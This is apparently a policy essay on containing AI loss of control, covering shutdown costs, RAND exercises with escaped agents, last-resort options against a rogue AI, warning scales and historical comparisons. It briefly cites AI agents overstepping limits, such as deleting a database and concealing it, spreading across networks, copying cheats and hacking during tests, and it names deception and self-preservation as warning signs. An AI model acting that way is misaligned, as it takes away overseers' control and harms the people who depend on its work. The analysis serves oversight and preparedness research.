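Leaders should order a shutdown when the probability of harm without it is at least the shutdown's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. If the shutdown would cost a tenth as much as the harm, they should act once they are 10% sure the harm would otherwise occur.

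### Food, medicine and power

A Class 1 shutdown of networks would quickly disrupt food supplies. Shops use networks to order and pay for stock, and hauliers use them to plan deliveries. Gruetzemacher warns that an outage lasting days could cause severe shortages or supply chain collapse. It would also delay medicines.

Cutting off electricity in a Class 2 shutdown would be far worse. Water pumps, refrigerators and hospital ventilators would stop once their backup power ran out, and losing natural gas in midwinter would leave homes in a cold country without heating. Gruetzemacher expects such measures to affect billions of people and would reserve them for when humanity was about to lose control altogether.

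The cost of containment depends heavily on how long it lasts, so slow removal of the cause makes it more expensive even if nothing else goes wrong. A warehouse may have enough stock to cover a two-day outage, but not one that lasts until investigators have searched every network.

As dependence on AI grows, a shutdown does more harm, because the work the AI systems were doing also stops. When the invented welfare office still had 60 caseworkers, it could have switched off its agents without delaying any claims. With 34 caseworkers, each deciding 35 claims a week, about 800 of the 2,000 weekly claims would go undecided, and with eight caseworkers, 1,720 would.

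Suppose that a national shutdown would cost $0.5 trillion today and prevent $10 trillion of harm, and that growing dependence doubles its cost every two years:

| Years from now | Cost of the shutdown | How sure leaders need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 trillion | 5% |
| 2 | $1 trillion | 10% |
| 4 | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 6 | $4 trillion | 40% |
| 8 | $8 trillion | 80% |

After about eight and a half years, the shutdown would cost more than the harm it prevents, and leaders would be right to refuse it even if they were certain the harm would occur. These figures are invented, and the harm from leaving the systems running would probably grow too, so the last column would rise more slowly. But if the cost of stopping grows faster than the harm, leaders need stronger evidence to justify a shutdown the longer they wait.

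Gruetzemacher proposes reducing the harm of a shutdown in advance, with more resilient food and medicine supplies and spare power infrastructure. Leaders who expect a shutdown to do manageable harm are more likely to order one when it is needed. Food stores would also help in a war or after a storm. Another reason to prepare, given by Jackson (2026) in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, is that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread.

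Gruetzemacher calls this kind of preparation politically tractable because nobody has to slow down AI development. That may be too hopeful, since Gruetzemacher also says no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Stored food would also do little for the welfare office, which needs skilled staff.

### RAND's search for an off switch

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND study by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four two-hour exercises with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

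The players' first problem was that the right response depended on who was responsible. They wanted to deter China from further aggression if it had attacked, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if AI agents had escaped control. They doubted that the United States could do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

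The players also judged that the government had a poor ability to shut down networked machines. It would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. The players did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what side effects to expect. They wanted manual backups for machines, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a plan written before the crisis.

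The exercises are more useful as evidence about preparation, because people who had held senior posts could not point to a plan they would use. They are not evidence that such an attack is likely, because Smith and colleagues chose the scenario.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked for measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. All three options he examined have serious weaknesses:

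- Nuclear explosions high above the ground would create pulses that damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Ordinary buildings would weaken the effect, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
- Shutting down the internet would require control over many organisations in many countries, and some connections would probably survive. A shutdown could contain an AI system but would not remove it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.
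- Specialised AI tools could hunt down the system or compete with it for computing power. They would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI system that has spread around the world, which makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, so his conclusion does not apply to an incident caught early. Gruetzemacher relies on some of Vermeer's work and reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so their agreement about the cost of extreme measures is not fully independent.

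In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the earlier stages. They want developers to agree on when to raise an alarm, rehearse their procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment. They define loss of control more loosely than the Safety Report does, requiring only that human oversight fails to constrain an AI system adequately and that the consequences could be catastrophic. Their definition therefore includes incidents that a developer could still end with little disruption. If Vermeer is right about the last resorts, these early measures are a better use of resources.

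### Who could act, and how fast

Developers can act first because they run the machines and are the most likely to see early signs. Gruetzemacher thinks that without much stronger regulation, only developers could keep an adversarial incident from growing beyond Class 0. In 2026 they could stop a test within hours, although OpenAI needed ten days to be sure it had shut down every version of the models involved. No developer can order a network operator or a power company to shut anything down.

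Governments have more authority but are less ready to use it. California, New York and the EU require developers to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit, points out that the US has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. China has gone further in its formal planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it does not show that they could contain an AI system.

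If an AI system were running in many countries, no government could contain it alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, suggests extending existing arrangements, because international bodies can use them without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could adapt its crisis procedures to financial shocks caused by AI. That would save time in a banking crisis, but it would not give anyone the power to switch off a data centre.

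Narrow measures are the fastest. An automatic halt inside one company can happen without a meeting, while a national shutdown requires evidence, legal authority and the help of private firms. Several governments would also have to agree on what had happened before they acted together. In the RAND exercises, a week passed before the players learned who was behind the attack.

### Finding a trigger for a gradual loss

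Emergency plans are poorly suited to gradual loss of control. Gruetzemacher's framework includes it in a category called "slow capture", in which people lose control over years as they grow more dependent on AI. Because no AI system intends this, the framework treats it as accidental and assigns it automatic halts. But those halts are meant for processes that move too fast for people to keep up with, so a gradual change, such as an office losing one caseworker a month, would never trigger them.

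A halt would also leave the cause in place. In the welfare office, the cause is lost skill, which would take about two years to rebuild, and the director could not keep the agents off for that long.

A more basic difficulty is knowing when to begin. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (emergency). It lists seven kinds of behaviour as warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Beyond a certain point on the scale, people can no longer restore the systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

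The scale gives officials and engineers a shared vocabulary, but its levels are loosely worded. The conditions for Level 4, "severe", include three or more warning signs in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The Replit agent's deletion of a database, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it, meets all of these. Level 4 also mentions widespread incidents, and it is unclear whether a case must meet every condition. If it only has to meet some, the deletion counts as severe even though the owner recovered the database by hand.

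Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually as AI systems gain influence over decisions. Yet all seven warning signs concern what AI systems do, so the warning level would stay the same if well-behaved agents took over an office while its staff stopped checking them.

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the right ones. They wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten cases. Five cases warranted an international response, two warranted a lesser alert, and three fell outside the criteria. The method worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for individually small harms, which it caught only by grouping related cases.

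Existing laws have a similar weakness. California's Senate Bill 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The welfare office's $8.4 million in missing payments is less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold. EU rules for financial firms use much lower thresholds, such as €100,000 in losses, and require firms to add up incidents with the same root cause. Under similar rules, the office would have passed €100,000 in the first month, but only if somebody had realised that 3,000 small shortfalls had the same cause.

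For harms that continue without a clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Banks already do this with fraud, which never stops entirely but has a usual level. The choice of baseline matters a great deal when the decline is slow. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of planted errors, and the share falls by 4 percentage points a year. An alarm set for a drop of more than 5 points from the previous year will never go off, while one set for any share below 75% will go off after four years, when the share reaches 74%.

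### Review dates, limits on delegation and manual capacity

A scheduled review can prompt a decision about whether to keep an AI system, even if no alarm has gone off. For example, the welfare agents' authority to decide claims could expire every year unless someone outside the office renewed it. If nobody did, caseworkers would decide the claims again, so anyone who wanted to keep the agents would have to argue for renewal.

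The review has to happen while people still have enough skill to take the work back. If unused skill declines at a continuous rate of 20% a year and a service needs at least half the original skill, people have about 3.5 years to withdraw. A yearly review gives them three chances to do so in that time, while a review every five years gives them none. In the welfare office, where staff were also leaving, the limit was about one year, so even a yearly review could come too late.

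Reviews can become as routine as any other approval, especially once refusal would stop people's payments. Giving the reviewer options short of refusal would help. For example, the eight remaining caseworkers could immediately take back 280 claims a week, 14% of the total, and train recruits on them while the agents handled the rest.

Limits on delegation work earlier, by keeping shutdowns from becoming more disruptive, and they don't require anyone to know whether an AI system is aligned. Apollo Research similarly focuses on deployment conditions because researchers still understand too little about how AI systems' own abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

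A useful limit on staff cuts would keep enough caseworkers for the work that must continue during a shutdown. Suppose 600 of the office's 2,000 weekly claims come from people with no other income. Deciding these by hand takes 18 caseworkers, so the office would have to keep at least 18 instead of eight. A shutdown would still leave nearly 1,400 claims waiting each week, but the people in greatest need would be paid, and the director could keep the agents off for longer.

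The 18 caseworkers would have to stay able to do the work themselves. For one week every three months, the office could switch off the agents and count how many urgent claims the staff decide correctly. If the count fell below 600, the office would give the agents no additional work until the staff could reach that number. These regular tests would reveal a gradual loss of skill and require the office to act on it.

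Keeping manual capacity would cost ten extra salaries every year for an emergency that may never come. Societies have given up many manual skills without regret, such as connecting telephone calls by hand, and preserving them all would be wasteful. The case for keeping manual capacity is strongest where an interruption would quickly harm people and no other provider could step in. Public offices are probably the easiest place to start, because no competitor can take their work by dismissing its last caseworkers to save money.

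## Comparison with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and market crashes

People designed emergency shutdowns, food stores and trading halts for other dangers. There is little evidence on how a loss of control over AI might go, and some of it comes from how those dangers developed and how far people managed to correct them.

People can easily pick comparisons that suit their conclusions. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used how often comparable cases had ended badly, such as the arrival of new species and faulty consumer products, to estimate the danger from superhuman AI. The estimated chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the comparison. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side of an argument responds with its own set of cases. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which cases someone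 must rely on to reach a high or low figure. For example, people should worry more if they give more weight to what humans have done to other animals.

Comparing how catastrophes develop is less open to this problem than comparing how often they happen, as long as one asks the same questions about each:

- How fast does the harm grow?
- How soon do people notice it?
- Do they understand the cause?
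- Does the harm stop when people remove the cause?
- Do the people and institutions that could correct it survive?

### Nuclear war

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10. After officers detected the launch and briefed the president, the president might have only a few minutes to decide on a response.

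With so little time, a false alarm can be as dangerous as an attack. On 9 November 1979, US warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the raw data from radars and satellites, found no sign of an attack and stood down within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

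Both alarms ended well because people either had a second source of evidence or knew enough to doubt the first, and because they did not have to act on the machine's warning. An office where AI agents both decide the cases and report on their own work has no second source.

After a real explosion, nobody would doubt the cause. But nobody can recall a missile, and much of the harm would continue after the last one had landed. Radioactive fallout fades quickly at first. The US government's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives this approximation for the dose rate t hours after an explosion:

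dose rate = dose rate after one hour × t^(−1.2)

The dose rate falls to about 1% of its one-hour level after two days and to about 0.1% after two weeks.

Soot from burning cities could do harm for much longer. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C and was still about 4°C colder ten years later. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after such a war could kill more than 5 billion people. Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise that high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a smaller war and found far less soot at that height than Robock's group had assumed.

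Countries attacked in a nuclear war would lose many of the officials, doctors and engineers they would need to recover. Countries far from the fighting might keep their governments but run short of food.

The most successful efforts to reduce the danger of nuclear war have come before any such war began. The world's arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today because the build-up of weapons was slow enough to give governments decades to negotiate. Nearly all the chances to prevent an abrupt AI takeover would also come before it began.

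### COVID-19

In January 2020, Qun Li and colleagues estimated from the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan that the COVID-19 epidemic was doubling every 7.4 days. Steven Sanche and colleagues, who also used data on travel within China, estimated a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days.

Jonathan Pekar and colleagues used the genomes of early virus samples to estimate when the virus began to spread among people. Their best estimate was 18 November 2019, with a range from 23 October to 8 December. Wuhan's health authority announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, and China closed off the city on 23 January.

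With the slower doubling time of 7.4 days, infections would have grown about 56-fold between 18 November and the announcement, and about 480-fold by the lockdown. At that pace, steady correction works only if the delay is under about 11 days. China waited 66 days and then had to stop almost all contact between people rather than gently reduce it.

Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer COVID-19 cases if it had acted one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. These figures imply that cases doubled every four to five days. They come from a model, but they agree with the simpler calculation that acting a few days earlier or later mattered more than almost anything else.

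Scientists identified the cause quickly, and Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, less than two weeks after the announcement. Understanding how it spread took far longer. The World Health Organization did not plainly tell the public until 2021 that the virus could travel through the air of a badly ventilated room. For over a year, people knew which virus was the cause but still put much of their effort into disinfecting surfaces.

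A harm is much easier to contain if it is visible before it spreads. SARS, which is caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. Health workers ended the outbreak within months by isolating patients, which worked because people with SARS rarely infected anyone before they felt ill, whereas people with COVID-19 often did. AI agents that copy a cheat from one another are more like COVID-19, because they can pass the cheat on before anyone has looked at their work.

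Once COVID-19 had spread around the world, nobody could eliminate the virus, but vaccines and acquired immunity reduced the harm. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The World Health Organization estimates that about 14.9 million more people than normal had died by the end of 2021.

Societies kept the means to correct the harm during the COVID-19 pandemic, though under strain. Britain's prime minister spent three nights in intensive care in April 2020, and his government carried on without him. Dozens of countries postponed elections, but most held them later. Laboratories, factories and regulators kept working throughout and ended the emergency.

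### Climate change

People understood climate change long before it did much damage. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. The best estimate is still 3°C.

The air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, 316 in 1959 and 425 in 2024. The excess over the natural level grew fourfold in those 65 years, doubling about every 32 years. At that pace, a steady correction could tolerate a delay of at most about 47 years, which is also the time since the Charney panel reported. This limit applies only loosely to a whole planet, but people can evidently use up even decades of allowable delay.

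Annual emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. The delay in cutting them has come almost entirely from slow decisions and slow action. Emitters get the benefit of burning fuel, while much of the harm falls on other people, often in other countries and later decades. Governments also fear that strict limits would send industry abroad. These obstacles closely resemble the competition that could stop companies and countries from taking work back from AI. Anyone who expects a slow loss of control to be correctable because there is plenty of time needs to explain why the response would be better than the response to climate change.

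The world has begun to correct course on climate change. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century under current policies, down from projections of well over 3°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Much of the improvement came from solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which are now so cheap that people often buy them without thinking about the climate.

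If emissions stopped, the warming would roughly stop too. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared climate models in 2020 and found that 50 years after emissions ended, the temperature would be between 0.36°C lower and 0.29°C higher than on the day they ended. But Susan Solomon and colleagues concluded in 2009 that warming from carbon dioxide is largely irreversible for 1,000 years, and the sea would go on rising for centuries. People can therefore stop this process and stay in control of their energy supply, but they can't repair the damage.

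### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, years before anyone observed the damage.

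Scientists expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). But the lowest values over Antarctica, which occur in mid-October, fell by 40% between 1975 and 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the loss in May 1985.

A popular story has it that NASA's software had rejected the low readings and that nobody looked at them until the British paper appeared. Bhartia and McPeters, who both work at NASA, say this is wrong. The software did flag values far below 200 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because it had no model of an atmosphere with so little. But staff found the problem within hours of processing the data. The delays came from elsewhere:

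1. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites had seen the low values. His letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments.
2. NASA's computers were about nine months behind, so nobody there processed the October 1983 data until June 1984.
3. NASA then compared the readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported normal values, about twice as high, probably because of an operator's mistake.
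4. Correct readings from the ground arrived only after the next Antarctic spring, in October 1984. NASA presented its first map of the hole in August 1985.

The satellite had thus measured the hole 22 months before NASA showed it to other scientists. Better sensors would have helped little, because the delay came from processing and checking the data. A correct warning that contradicts a trusted source looks like an instrument fault. Averaging could also have hidden the hole, because it is often off-centre from the pole and disappears in a mean taken around a whole circle of latitude. The director of the invented welfare office likewise missed the seasonal workers by looking only at average payments.

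The British measurements nearly ended in the early 1980s, when the British Antarctic Survey was looking for savings and considered stopping them because nothing seemed to be changing. An organisation that tests its staff with planted errors will be tempted to stop for the same reason after five years of good results.

### How people corrected it

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the British paper. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out CFCs predated the discovery of the ozone hole, and that the discovery arguably did not directly influence the signing, although it did much to persuade the public and politicians to accept the limits. So governments began to act on a theory and moved faster once they had seen the damage.

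The first version of the Montreal Protocol only halved the use of CFCs in rich countries, which would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use there by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Mostafa Tolba, who helped negotiate the treaty, called this "start and strengthen", according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. Poorer countries got more time to adapt and a fund to help them. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years.

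Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but the ozone layer is recovering very slowly because the most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A later estimate in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s. About a century will have passed between the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone and the ozone layer's recovery, although the most important decisions took less than twenty years.

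Even now, someone who judged the treaty by the 2026 ozone hole alone would wrongly conclude that it had failed. The hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, says recovery is still on track. Unusual winds kept the air over Antarctica cold, and the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with as many harmful chemicals in the air as in 2000.

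The treaty also has a gap. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that about 3.6% escapes. Factories' use of these chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If nothing changes, the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes will be delayed by about seven years. The EU AI Act's exemption for research may be a similar gap, since lawmakers wrote it before AI agents broke into other companies' computers during tests.

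Several conditions made the correction possible. Scientists had measured ozone at the same place since the 1950s. A small number of chemical companies made the CFCs and could make substitutes, so most people gave up nothing they cared about. Once emissions fell, the remaining gas decayed on its own. Observers could also detect violations from a distance. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

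Another condition was that governments did not need CFCs to think, negotiate or enforce a treaty. Banning them meant giving up some spray cans and an old kind of refrigerator. If a government restricted AI agents after relying on them for ten years, it might lose the systems it had used to draft the law, check the evidence and run the inspections.

Gradual loss of control meets few of these conditions at present. There are no long records of how well people oversee AI, and the problem does not shrink on its own once people stop adding to it. It comes closest to meeting the condition on the number of companies, because only a handful develop the most capable models. A limit on those companies would be much easier to enforce than one on every office that uses AI.

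### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand. This time the program sold according to trading volume alone, regardless of price or time.

Trading volume failed as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. Fast trading programs began to pass the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors who wanted to get out sold more than 80,000 in total, and those who wanted to get in bought only about 50,000, according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). In the last four and a half minutes the price fell by more than 5%.

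At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The two US market regulators date the rebound from this pause (SEC and CFTC, 2010). The selling program that had set off the fall kept running until 2:51, by then selling into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause stopped the fall because it broke the loop in which selling caused more selling, and gave people time to notice that the contracts were cheap.

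At about the same time, some individual shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) counts more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their value moments before. Most prices had recovered by three o'clock, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel those 20,000 trades. They could do so because a trade is an entry in a record, and everyone involved accepted the authority of whoever kept that record. Investors who had sold at 55% below the earlier price still had to bear the loss, because their trades were not cancelled.

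Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself. The regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days (SEC 2010) and their final report on 30 September, 147 days after the event. Even the final report did not settle the cause. In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

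Exchanges acted before the market fall of 2010 was fully explained. They had been able to halt the whole market since the crash of October 1987, but the 2010 fall was too small to trigger a halt. From June 2010 they also paused trading in individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes, and since 2013 they have kept each share's price within a band around its recent level. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, market-wide halts stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. On 24 August 2015, however, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds added to the confusion by making it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

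The flash crash is encouraging for fast, accidental failures among AI agents, because it shows that people can stop a process they don't yet understand. But it ended well partly because the harm was easy to undo, the market could do without trading for five seconds, and human investors outside the automated trading knew roughly what the shares were worth. If only the fast programs had been able to value a company, people could not have used the pause to reassess prices.

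### The cases side by side

In the table, M marks entries that people have measured or documented, P marks projections from models, and C marks conjecture.

| Case | How fast harm grows | Time to notice | Cause understood? | Stops when the cause is removed? | Do the means of correction survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10 to 30 minutes from launch to impact (M) | Minutes, with false alarms (M) | Yes, after an explosion (C) | Explosions stop, but cooling could last ten years or more (P) | Partly, mostly in countries outside the war (C) |
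| COVID-19 | Doubled every 2 to 7 days (M) | 3 to 10 weeks (M) | Virus within weeks, spread through the air after more than a year (M) | Nobody could remove it (M) | Yes, under strain (M) |
| Climate change | Excess carbon dioxide doubles about every 32 years (M) | Theory came decades before the damage (M) | Yes (M) | Warming stops but lasts for centuries (P) | Yes, so far (M) |
| Ozone depletion | 40% lower in nine years over Antarctica in October (M) | 5 to 10 years (M) | Proposed in 1974, before the damage was seen (M) | Yes, over 50 to 90 years (P) | Yes (M) |
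| Flash crash | More than 5% in under five minutes (M) | Seconds (M) | After 5 months, with disputes for years (M) | Stopped before anyone removed the trigger (M) | Yes (M) |
| Abrupt AI takeover | Days to about two years (C) | Hours, or too late (C) | Perhaps not in time (C) | Unlikely if the system resists (C) | Unlikely (C) |
| Gradual loss of control | About one year to several decades (C) | Months to decades, or never (C) | In part, with experts divided (C) | Only if people can still do the work (C) | They weaken as control is lost (C) |

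Every entry for the two kinds of loss of control is conjecture. The closest measurements come from the 2026 hacking tests, which involved far smaller incidents.

The speed of a harm does not, by itself, reliably predict whether people will correct it. They largely reversed a market crash that took minutes, but have only begun to correct climate change, the slowest harm compared here. Ozone depletion was also slow, and scientists understood the cause of both early. People's progress in correcting the two differed because of how much they had to give up and how long the gases would remain in the atmosphere after emissions stopped.

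Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are a biased sample. The record includes only catastrophes that left survivors, so it may make correction look easier than it is. Nuclear war, which might have left no survivors, appears only as false alarms.

### Is gradual loss of control different?

Several older dangers also weaken the institutions that would have to correct them, so this effect, at least as literally described, is not unique to gradual loss of control over AI. Kulveit and colleagues' "Gradual Disempowerment" relies heavily on the view that the effect distinguishes gradual loss of control from other catastrophes.

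War destroys governments, and a nuclear attack might target them first. Disease has also destroyed governments. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, and his sons were still recovering from a war over the succession when the Spanish arrived. Companies that profit from fossil fuels have interfered with governments more mildly, by spending money to delay laws that would limit them.

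Authoritarian rule is the closest comparison to losing control of AI, because authoritarian rulers set out to disable the means of correcting them. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later parliament passed a law that let his government legislate without it. By mid-July his was the only legal party. Each step had a legal form, but by the end no German institution could remove him, and it took foreign armies to end his rule in 1945.

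Control can also pass slowly to an organisation that people have hired to do a job. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the British East India Company, a trading firm, the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company already had an army, and the taxes paid for a larger one. Emperors kept their title until 1857, long after losing nearly everything else. The British parliament slowly brought the company under control from 1773, but parliament answered to British voters, so this did not return power to Indians.

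A better version of the claim is that in all these cases, even after an institution had failed, those in power still needed people to cooperate. In February 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent soldiers against crowds in Manila. The soldiers refused to fire on them, and he fled within days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the largely nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that large peaceful movements succeed partly because soldiers, officials and workers stop cooperating. Movements with better prospects may also be more likely to stay peaceful, so the figures do not prove that noncooperation explains the difference. Chenoweth has also found that peaceful campaigns succeeded much less often after 2010.

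Even mass death could increase survivors' bargaining power because their labour was needed, though whether they gained influence depended on politics. The Black Death killed between a third and half of England's population from 1348. Landowners tried to hold wages down by law, but they needed workers so badly that real wages roughly doubled over the following century. In much of eastern Europe, by contrast, landowners later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land.

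If AI systems did nearly all the work, including that of soldiers and police, these routes back would close, and a smaller population would gain no bargaining power. Dictatorships can also end after the dictator dies, as in Spain, which held free elections 19 months after Francisco Franco's death in 1975. An institution that runs on AI systems would not have to go through a change of generation. Other catastrophes damage people's ability to correct things, but the survivors can rebuild because their labour is still valuable. If AI systems fully replaced human workers, people's labour would lose its value even if nobody were harmed.

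No society has reached that point. Until one does, gradual loss of control can disable correction no more than a dictatorship can, and probably less, because nobody is trying to disable it. Countries may also reach that point at different times. German democracy returned after 1945 because other countries had kept their own institutions. A country that has handed everything over to AI could get help from one that has not, if that country is strong enough to provide it. If competition pushes every country to hand over its decisions within the same few years, there may be no country left that could help.

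People may also fail to notice a gradual loss of control if they prosper while it happens, whereas people under attack or lockdown know that something is wrong. Even in a dictatorship, many know exactly who is responsible. Climate change was similarly easy to miss for most of the twentieth century, when cheap fuel made people richer and only a few scientists measured the harm. But those scientists had a number that rose every year, and nobody yet has a comparable measure of human control over institutions.
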